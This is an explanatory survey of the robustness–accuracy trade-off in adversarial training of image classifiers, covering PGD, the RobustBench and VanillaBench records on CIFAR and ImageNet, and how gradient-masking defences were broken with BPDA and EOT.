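# Robustness–accuracy trade-off theorems and the record of adversarial training

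## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and four explanations of its cost

Image classifiers trained to withstand tiny, malicious changes to a picture tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. This pattern is called the robustness–accuracy trade-off. Several theorems show that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable under stated assumptions. They may not explain the trade-off seen in experiments, because results about idealised data need not hold for photographs.

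An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A computer stores the picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, a red, a green and a blue intensity for each pixel, and common file formats store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, an engineer picks a loss function, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and runs gradient descent, an algorithm that changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over a set of labelled pictures. The generalization gap is the difference between a network's performance on those training pictures and on new ones.

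Most of the experiments use a few public image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs at the same size but 100 classes, with 500 training photographs per class. ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes at a much higher resolution. Small early experiments often used MNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits.

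### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The phrase "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Solving this exactly was too hard, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. They found an adversarial example for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label assorted photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 intensity steps.

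On MNIST, adversarial distortions averaging about 0.06 made two small networks misclassify every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same networks. The distorted images also caused errors, at a lower rate, in networks trained separately on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who raises each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by ε changes the sum by ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. They argued that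 neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work, and used this idea to develop the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST (pixel values from 0 to 1), a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the attacked digits wrong.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. In the strict sense needed for experiments, an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within this budget so that the classifier errs.

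The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which papers also write as ε = 8 or ε = 0.031. It lets an intensity of 128 become anything from 120 to 136, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. All 3,072 intensities in an image may shift at once, each in its own direction. Changing every intensity by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, while L2 experiments on CIFAR-10 commonly allow 36/255, or about 0.14, so results under the two norms are not interchangeable.

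### Standard accuracy and robust accuracy

For a classifier f and n test pictures x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, standard accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that f labels correctly:

$$\mathrm{acc}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Robust accuracy replaces the statement with a stricter one:

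$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big(f(\tilde{x})=y_i\ \text{for every}\ \tilde{x}\ \text{with}\ \lVert\tilde{x}-x_i\rVert\le\varepsilon\big)$$

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under every change within the budget. Those changes include no change at all, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. The accuracy cost of a robust model is the number of percentage points by which its standard accuracy falls below that of a comparable ordinary model.

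The second formula is hard to evaluate because it contains the words "for every". Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard in general, as Prach and Lampert (2024) note in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, and in practice this rules it out for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches for an altered picture that the network mislabels. If the attack finds one, the network fails on the original picture. If it finds none, the test counts a success, even though the search may have missed such a picture. The measured figure is therefore only an upper estimate of the true value.

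*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept 56.1% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against the same attack with twenty steps. Only the search effort differed between these tests, so a weak attack can overstate robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The network's true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, and the experiment doesn't show how much lower it might be.

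Two practices help avoid overestimates of robust accuracy. Since 2020 most groups have reported results on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Researchers also use adaptive attacks, which they design with full knowledge of the particular defence under test; many published defences looked strong until somebody tried such an attack. For a few kinds of network, it is also possible to prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a network's output can never move further than its input does, and its score for the correct class exceeds every other score by more than √2·ε, then no L2 change of size ε or less can alter the label. Prach and Lampert count the images that meet this condition to get a certified robust accuracy, which can underestimate the true robust accuracy.

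### Adversarial training, step by step

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst altered version of each picture that an attack can find. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big(\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, 𝒟 for the data distribution (the probabilities with which pictures and labels occur), and S for the set of changes within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximization with the network held fixed, and the trainer solves the outer minimization.

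For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss. It begins at a random point within the budget around x and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Taking only its sign keeps the direction that raises the loss and discards the rate, so each pixel moves by the full step α. This suits the L-infinity norm, which limits each pixel's change independently of the others. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, in units of 1/255.

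A picture with two pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier computes the score 0.04·p₁ − 0.02·p₂ − 2.9 and answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The picture shows a cat and has p₁ = 130 and p₂ = 100. Its score is 5.2 − 2.0 − 2.9 = 0.3, so the classifier is right, and the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.554. The gradient of the loss is about −0.017 for the first pixel and +0.009 for the second. Starting from the picture itself, a step of 2 in the direction of these signs gives p₁ = 128 and p₂ = 102. Both are within 8 of their original values, so the projection does not change them. The score falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 0.607.

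Two more steps bring the score to −0.06, and the classifier labels the picture "dog". A fourth step reaches (122, 108), with a score of −0.18 and a loss of 0.787. A fifth would reach (120, 110), but each pixel would then be ten levels from the original, so the projection returns it to (122, 108). In this linear case, that corner has the highest loss of any point in the budget. Changing two pixels by eight levels each moved the score by 0.48. The same change to every value in a picture with 3,072 values would move it by 737 if the weights had the same average size.

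Then comes the outer step. The trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the attacked picture and not at the original, and moves the weights a little way against it:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The learning rate η sets how far the weights move. In the example, with η = 0.00001, the weights become about 0.0407 and −0.0194, and the score of the attacked picture rises from −0.18 to −0.035, so it is still misclassified, but by a smaller margin. In practice the trainer averages this gradient over a batch of pictures, then computes new attacks on the next batch against the updated weights.

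Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, guarantees that the gradient at the worst point is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss, but only for smooth functions and a true maximum. The usual neural networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not guarantee that this procedure works. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead. They restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The loss on attacked pictures also fell steadily during training. The strength of the inner attack matters, however. At large budgets, networks they trained on the one-step fast gradient sign method fitted that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

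Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure the computation in forward passes, one forward pass being a single run of the network on a batch of pictures. An ordinary training iteration takes about three, one to compute the loss and roughly two for the gradient with respect to the weights. Each PGD step takes about two, since it needs a forward pass and a gradient with respect to the picture. Ten steps take 20, and the weight update brings the plain min-max method to 23, nearly eight times as many as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES, a variant whose loss compares the network's outputs on the attacked and the unaltered picture, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between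 Robustness and Accuracy*. That comparison brings the total to 27, nine times as many as ordinary training.

### Four explanations of the cost

Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from the start. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Researchers have proposed four kinds of explanation, and more than one could be true. The loss of standard accuracy and the low robust accuracy may also have different causes.

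The conflict may come from the data distribution itself. The Bayes-optimal classifier for a distribution has the lowest possible standard error, and it uses every property of the picture that helps to predict the label. Some of these properties may be non-robust features, which an attacker can reverse within the budget, such as a faint texture spread over the whole picture. If the best classifier depends on such features, a robust classifier has to do without them, and more data or computing power will not recover the lost standard accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution and proves that this happens for it.

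This explanation would gain support if the accuracy loss persisted as training sets and networks grew, or if it rose with the attacker's budget. Tsipras and colleagues reported some evidence of both. With few training images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With more, the robust models became less accurate than the ordinary ones, and on the full training sets standard accuracy declined as the budget increased. The most direct evidence would be pairs of images from different classes that lie within twice the budget of each other. An attacker can move both images in such a pair to the same point between them, so no classifier can label both correctly under attack.

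Another possible explanation is a shortage of data. A classifier that is both accurate and robust might exist, but 50,000 images may not be enough to find it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how robust training on too little data can also lower standard accuracy. In its example, the true function is a staircase. A smooth curve fitted to a few points on it is nearly a straight line, which misses the steps but stays close to the staircase overall. If the curve must also be flat near each point, as the staircase is, it bends to meet these constraints and ends up far from the staircase elsewhere.

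If this explanation is right, the cost should shrink as the training set grows, and the gap between training and test accuracy should be especially large for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed with more labelled data, though Tsipras and colleagues plotted the opposite trend. Prach and Lampert found that networks designed for robustness could fit their training data robustly but still did poorly on test images. A theorem in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) limits how general the explanation can be. It shows that the number of examples sufficient for every data distribution is no larger for robust learning than for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Robust learning can therefore need many more examples only on particular distributions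 where ordinary learning is unusually easy.

A disagreement about human performance underlies both explanations. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the changes are imperceptible by definition, so a human observer is already both accurate and robust, and the data distribution cannot be the cause of the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore.

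The trade-off may also come from weak models or weak training methods. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the problem of weak models with points in a plane. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but once each point becomes a small square containing all its permitted changes, the boundary has to wind between the squares, which takes a more flexible network. When they trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks assigned every picture to the same class, though ordinary training of the same networks succeeded. Poor robust accuracy on the training pictures would be the sign of a model that is too small. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that size fully explains the trade-off, since large networks can fit even random labels. The training procedure may be at fault instead. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) traces the trade-off to training that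 fits the hardest attacked pictures too closely and so complicates the boundary. A new loss or architecture that improved both standard and robust accuracy would support this family of explanations, but only if the training data stayed the same, since larger robust networks have often been trained on larger datasets.

The last possibility is that the attack changes what the picture shows. The budget is meant to keep changes too small to affect the correct label, but it can fail to do so. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey. A budget of 8/255 is too small for that, but Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 horse that people no longer call a horse after the attack. The benchmark still counts any answer other than "horse" as an error. The same thing can happen during training, where the network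 then learns to attach the old label to a picture it no longer fits. Their preliminary results suggest that this does happen.

A test on people could support this explanation. Researchers would show them the altered pictures without the originals, give them time, and see whether they still choose the original label. Attacks on a robust network fool people more readily than attacks on an ordinary one, so a test with pictures made against weak networks could miss the effect. If people and a robust network misclassified largely the same pictures, part of the network's shortfall would be due to the benchmark, and human performance would no longer show that perfect robustness is possible.

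## What adversarial training has cost on image benchmarks, 2017 to 2026

Measurements of how much accuracy adversarial training loses usually start with the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on unmodified images by 7.9 percentage points, and it kept 45.8% accuracy against their strongest attack. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 99.2% with ordinary training to 98.8% with adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 0.3. That network labelled 89.3% of the digits correctly when the attacker ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it.

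Their experiments gave them some reason to expect this. For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, and a version ten times as wide, with up to 640 filters (small pattern detectors) in a layer. After PGD training, wider networks had lower loss on attacked pictures in both datasets. Even without adversarial training, wider networks resisted one-step attacks a little better, mainly at small budgets.

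They also tested attackers who could not see the network and had to compute their changes on a substitute. The network's accuracy under PGD was 64.2% when the substitute was an independently trained robust copy and 86.0% when it was an ordinary copy. The latter is barely below the network's accuracy on unaltered images. These higher figures do not count as robust accuracy, which in this field assumes an attacker with full access to the network.

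Later attacks lowered the 45.8% only slightly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack, lists the network at 87.14% standard accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues had invited other researchers to attack their networks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best attack on their CIFAR-10 list eventually beat the second-best by only 0.03 percentage points. Because separate groups reached such similar results, the true value is probably not far below 44%, although their agreement doesn't prove it.

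### The rules of RobustBench

Croce and colleagues started the leaderboard because there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and it was often unclear which of their defences worked. The leaderboard uses the same two attack budgets for all CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm, and a budget of 4/255 in the L-infinity norm for all ImageNet models. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, moves each value by about 2.3 of the 255 intensity steps, though the attacker may concentrate it on fewer pixels.

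AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

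The RobustBench leaderboard excludes three kinds of classifier. The first is networks whose gradient with respect to the image is generally zero, for instance because they round the pixel values, which leaves PGD no direction to follow. The second is networks that make random choices while classifying, because their answer to the same image can differ between runs. The third is networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image, because it is very hard to compute gradients through that step. Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds mostly make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. They concede that the rule may bias the leaderboard, which would omit even a sound defence of an excluded kind.

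A new leaderboard entry also needs a public paper, and its creators must share the trained weights so the organisers can repeat the test. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat attacks that do. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy measured with any attack, which matters for the current record.

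Among the collected models, Croce and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 model with high robustness at 8/255 was noticeably less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. The L-infinity models were also less well calibrated. A classifier is well calibrated if, say, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The L-infinity models were mostly underconfident, with an average calibration error of 21%, against 4% for an ordinary model. Rescaling the scores after training closed much of this gap, but not all of it. The robust models were also worse at detecting images from outside the ten classes, but they often did better on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise, particularly when trained against L2 changes.

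### The best CIFAR-10 scores, year by year

The table lists the best result from each year in which the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 rose, with MeanSparse added at the end. The figures come from the leaderboard as of early April 2026. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to the basic design. "Lowest known" is the lowest robust accuracy under any attack. All accuracies are percentages.

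| Year | Network | Training images beyond CIFAR-10's own | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | extra images | 89.69 | 59.53 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra images | 91.10 | 65.88 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra images | 92.23 | 66.58 | 66.56 |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
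| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| 2024 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | same base model | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |

The top entry is by Bartoldson and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2024, the record for robust accuracy rose by 29.7 points, and the standard accuracy of the record holders rose by 6.5 points. Each new record holder beat the previous one on both measures, but this doesn't rule out a trade-off, which is a claim about what happens when everything else stays fixed. Over the same period, the networks grew several times larger, and the latest was trained on 6,000 times as many images as CIFAR-10 provides. The leaderboard does not count generated images as extra data, so it lists the 2024 record holder as using none.

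MeanSparse, the last row, is a step added to a network after adversarial training. It removes small variations around the average of the network's internal signals, on the idea that the attacker depends on these variations more than the classifier does. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names a MeanSparse network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack lowered that score. The added step is flat over a range of values, so its gradient there is zero, which hampers PGD. Attackers can get round this with BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation), which runs the network forwards unchanged but computes the gradient as though a smooth function replaced the flat step.

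With BPDA the robust accuracy drops to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. On an older CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse scored 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% with BPDA, against 71.07% for the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench gives 44.78% for MeanSparse, then 42.25% with BPDA, against 42.66% for the unmodified network. All these numbers are upper estimates, so they remove the evidence that MeanSparse helps without proving that it makes a network weaker. The best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 is therefore 73.71%, and no later leaderboard entry exceeds it.

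### VanillaBench: robust models against ordinary ones

Leaderboards of robust models almost never list the ordinary models needed to calculate how much accuracy was lost. Bunzel collected these references for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench tracks and subtracted the standard accuracy of the ordinary model from that of the robust one. Accuracy losses are therefore negative in the study, but they are given here as positive numbers.

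The measured accuracy loss depends heavily on the reference used. Several references come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. They include the accuracy of the best ordinary model on the dataset, the median model, and the median of the top ten. Bunzel computed each of these with and without models that used extra training data, and also used the best model available in the year each robust model appeared. The last reference is an ordinary network of the same architecture, with its accuracy taken from a published paper or a public model collection. It comes closest to isolating the loss from adversarial training, because the other references also count any advantage of a newer or larger design.

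Bunzel found a published figure for the exact architecture of 90 of the 186 models, used a related architecture's figure for 94, and found no match for the other two. The table lists the two kinds of comparison separately and gives mean accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Track | Models | Mean standard accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Cost against best ordinary model | Cost against median ordinary model | Same-architecture cost, stand-ins included | Same-architecture cost, direct matches only |
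|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

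In the direct matches, CIFAR-10 models lost about twice as much standard accuracy with the L-infinity budget of 8/255 as with the L2 budget of 0.5. That fits the idea that the loss grows with the attacker's power, though the two groups of models also differ in size and training data. At the same image size and budget, CIFAR-100 models lost nearly twice as much as CIFAR-10 models. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, and its classes are harder to tell apart. The larger loss could come from the shortage of data or from a greater dependence on non-robust features, and this comparison can't distinguish between the two.

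The ten most robust models in each track had higher standard accuracy than the average model. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 their mean standard accuracy was 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best ordinary model and 5.05 below the median one among those listed as using no extra data. The same two gaps were 5.70 and 4.90 points for the L2 track, 21.21 and 15.13 for CIFAR-100, and 13.06 and 4.56 for ImageNet. Bunzel ranked the models by AutoAttack alone, so the CIFAR-10 top ten includes two MeanSparse models and a third model that scores 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% under a stronger test. Ranking each model by its lowest known robust accuracy instead gives almost the same mean standard accuracy, 93.52%.

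Bunzel also averaged the robust models' standard accuracy by publication year. Each gap in the table below is the difference between that year's average and the accuracy of the best ordinary model available by then.

| Year | CIFAR-10 at 8/255: robust mean (%) | Gap (points) | ImageNet at 4/255: robust mean (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14 | 6.43 | – | – |
| 2019 | 86.99 | 12.38 | 62.56 | 24.98 |
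| 2020 | 84.56 | 14.94 | 60.25 | 29.95 |
| 2021 | 88.39 | 11.11 | – | – |
| 2022 | 87.50 | 12.00 | 72.64 | 18.36 |
| 2023 | 93.16 | 6.34 | 75.88 | 15.12 |
| 2024 | 91.42 | 8.08 | 77.35 | 13.65 |

Bunzel concludes that the gap has narrowed over time. This is right for ImageNet, but for CIFAR-10 it depends on the starting year, since the gap was larger in 2024 than in 2018. The 2018 figure compares a single robust model, by Mądry and colleagues, with the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model of that year, which scored 93.57%. One year later the best ordinary model reached 99.37%, and the gap nearly doubled although the robust models had hardly changed.

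### Problems with the VanillaBench figures

Some of the ordinary networks used as baselines are poor matches for the robust models. Many of the strongest robust models use WideResNet-70-16, but the baseline for that architecture is the accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, 95.34% on CIFAR-10. A larger ordinary network would probably score higher, so this choice may understate the cost of adversarial training.

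On CIFAR-100 there seems to be a mistake in the other direction. Bunzel puts the MeanSparse network, at 75.13%, 20.21 points below its stand-in. This implies that the stand-in scored 95.34%, which is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 used as a direct match on CIFAR-100 scores 80.75%. The largest same-architecture gap in the track, 34.48 points, also equals 95.34 minus the 60.86% of a robust WideResNet-70-16. The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.47 points is therefore too high, and the 13.96 from the ten direct matches is the one to use.

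Taking reference accuracies from published papers adds another problem, because two groups can train the same architecture to different accuracies. The reference for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is 96.0%, from the paper that introduced the design, while the ordinary network of that type on RobustBench scores 94.78%. This 1.2-point difference is large relative to an accuracy loss of about eight points. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary networks from an older training recipe when a better one was available, which again makes the loss look smaller if the robust models benefited from newer methods.

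On all three datasets, the best ordinary model "without extra data" has exactly the same accuracy as the best ordinary model overall. On ImageNet, the best overall is CoCa, an image-and-text model trained on very large outside collections. The filter for extra data evidently lets such models through, so the two sets of references differ less than their names suggest.

The averages also mix very different kinds of models. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 are failed defences with a robust accuracy below 2%, and their standard accuracies of 89% to 94% reduce the mean loss in standard accuracy. A five-layer network built for provable robustness raises it, with a standard accuracy of 44.73%, 54.77 points below the best ordinary model. The mean over all these models describes the literature, but it is a poor estimate of how much standard accuracy one would lose for a given level of robustness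 today.

Several figure captions in the study contradict its tables. According to one caption, no CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% standard accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%. Another puts the CIFAR-100 models' standard accuracy at 79% to 95%, but their mean in the tables is 66.61%. The numbers above come from the tables, which agree with the leaderboard.

The measured accuracy loss for a single model can vary with the choice of baseline as much as it does between tracks. The record-holding model by Bartoldson and colleagues has a standard accuracy of 93.68%, which is 1.1 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard, 2.3 below the published figure for the same design, and 5.8 below the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10. None of these comparisons is fair, because the first two use a much smaller network trained without the 300 million generated images, and the third uses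 a model with a different design and training data. A fair test would train an ordinary WideResNet-94-16 on the same images, but Bunzel lists that architecture among those with no published accuracy under ordinary training.

### ImageNet

ImageNet models are evaluated at half the L-infinity budget of the CIFAR models, but they must choose among 1,000 classes. All 30 have a reference model with the same architecture, and their clean accuracy is on average 8.52 points lower than the reference's. The differences range from 20.51 points below the reference to 0.39 above it. The small gain may be partly due to the older training recipe used for the references.

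As late as 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein noted in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that researchers had studied adversarial training closely on CIFAR and on older residual networks, but had not explored it on ImageNet with newer designs. They proposed a training scheme that works across designs and compared networks of very different sizes, including ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. The mean standard accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose by about 15 points between 2019 and 2024, as these designs arrived. Newer designs are also more accurate after ordinary training, so the smaller gap to the best ordinary model is not proof that adversarial training itself now sacrifices less accuracy.

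The top ImageNet model in Bunzel's list is a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, a large transformer, with 78.80% standard accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The gains from MeanSparse disappeared under BPDA in all three CIFAR cases, so the ImageNet result needs the same test before it counts as a record.

Adversarial training is harder to scale on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because attacks on the much larger images take more computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) calls this the main obstacle to larger runs. It also cites signs that scale helps, including the 50 million additional images behind the 2023 CIFAR-10 records and the strong ImageNet results of large networks such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. The leaderboard provides little evidence about much larger training sets, since 29 of its 30 ImageNet models used no additional data. A model trained on a web-sized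 dataset could beat every model listed without appearing there, so the ImageNet figures are best read as results for one training set.

### Where scores have stopped rising

Robust accuracy has plateaued most clearly on CIFAR-10 without extra or generated training images. TRADES, the 2019 method by Zhang and colleagues, reached 53.08% at a marginally smaller perturbation budget (0.031). In October 2020 a WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14%. The best such entry in April 2026 was a 2024 model with 58.09%, less than one point higher. Better methods improved robustness but did not reduce the loss in standard accuracy. The 2020 network has a standard accuracy of 85.29% and the 2024 one 86.10%, both below the 87.14% of the original 2017 network.

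Training on extra or generated images kept raising robust accuracy until 2024, but standard accuracy hardly changed after 2023. The record holders since then have standard accuracies between 93.2% and 93.7%. A few entries exceed 95% by combining a robust network with an ordinary one, but they lose some robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy rose from 36.88% in 2020 to 42.66% in 2023, which no later entry has beaten. Standard accuracy rose from 69.15% to 75.22% over the same period.

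At the L2 budget of 0.5, the remaining loss of standard accuracy may be small. The best CIFAR-10 model in that track has 95.51% standard accuracy, slightly above the 95.34% of its stand-in. However, that model also uses MeanSparse, and the stand-in is a smaller network.

Bunzel counted 98 CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 in 2026, the same number as in April, and the newest model anywhere on the leaderboard dated from 2024. It is difficult to tell whether progress has stopped or researchers have just stopped submitting models. A run like the one that set the 2024 record takes so much computation that few groups could repeat it, let alone go beyond it.

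## Defences that were published and then broken

Between 2017 and 2020, four groups of researchers retested published defences with stronger attacks and found that almost all of them were less robust than claimed. Many lost nearly all of their measured robust accuracy. MeanSparse, a later defence, lost about two points on CIFAR-10 when attackers switched to BPDA. The retests matter for the trade-off because many of the defences had kept most of an ordinary network's standard accuracy. Had they worked, they would have shown that a network can be robust without losing much standard accuracy.

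### How an attack can fail on a weak classifier

If the gradient that PGD follows is zero, noisy or misleading, the attack finds no adversarial examples and the defence looks strong. Researchers call this gradient masking.

In the worked example of PGD, the attack lowered the two-pixel classifier's score from 0.3 ("cat") to −0.18 ("dog"). Suppose a defender rounds the score to one decimal place before the classifier answers. The answers hardly change, since 0.3 stays 0.3 and −0.18 becomes −0.2. But the rounded score is flat between its jumps, so its gradient is zero and PGD never leaves the original picture. A tester would record the defence as a success, although the classifier would still label the altered picture from the worked example "dog". An attacker who knows about the rounding can use BPDA to compute the gradient without it, and PGD then takes the same four steps as before.

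Tests that run no attack can have the same problem. The CLEVER score uses a network's gradients to estimate how large a change it takes to fool the network. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) demonstrates this overestimate with a staircase function, which is flat between steps like the rounded score.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that a defence's own design makes useless. They found three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a rounding step or numerical instability. Stochastic gradients occur when the defence randomly changes the image or the network, so each gradient describes only one random draw. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of repeated computation, in which the derivatives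 multiply to extremely small or large values.

BPDA deals with shattered gradients. For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here t₁, …, tₙ are random versions of the transformation that the defence applies to the picture. When the defence's processing g is a long chain of steps, the attacker can set x = h(z) and search over z, choosing h so that g leaves h(z) unchanged (g(h(z)) = h(z)). The gradient then never has to pass through g.

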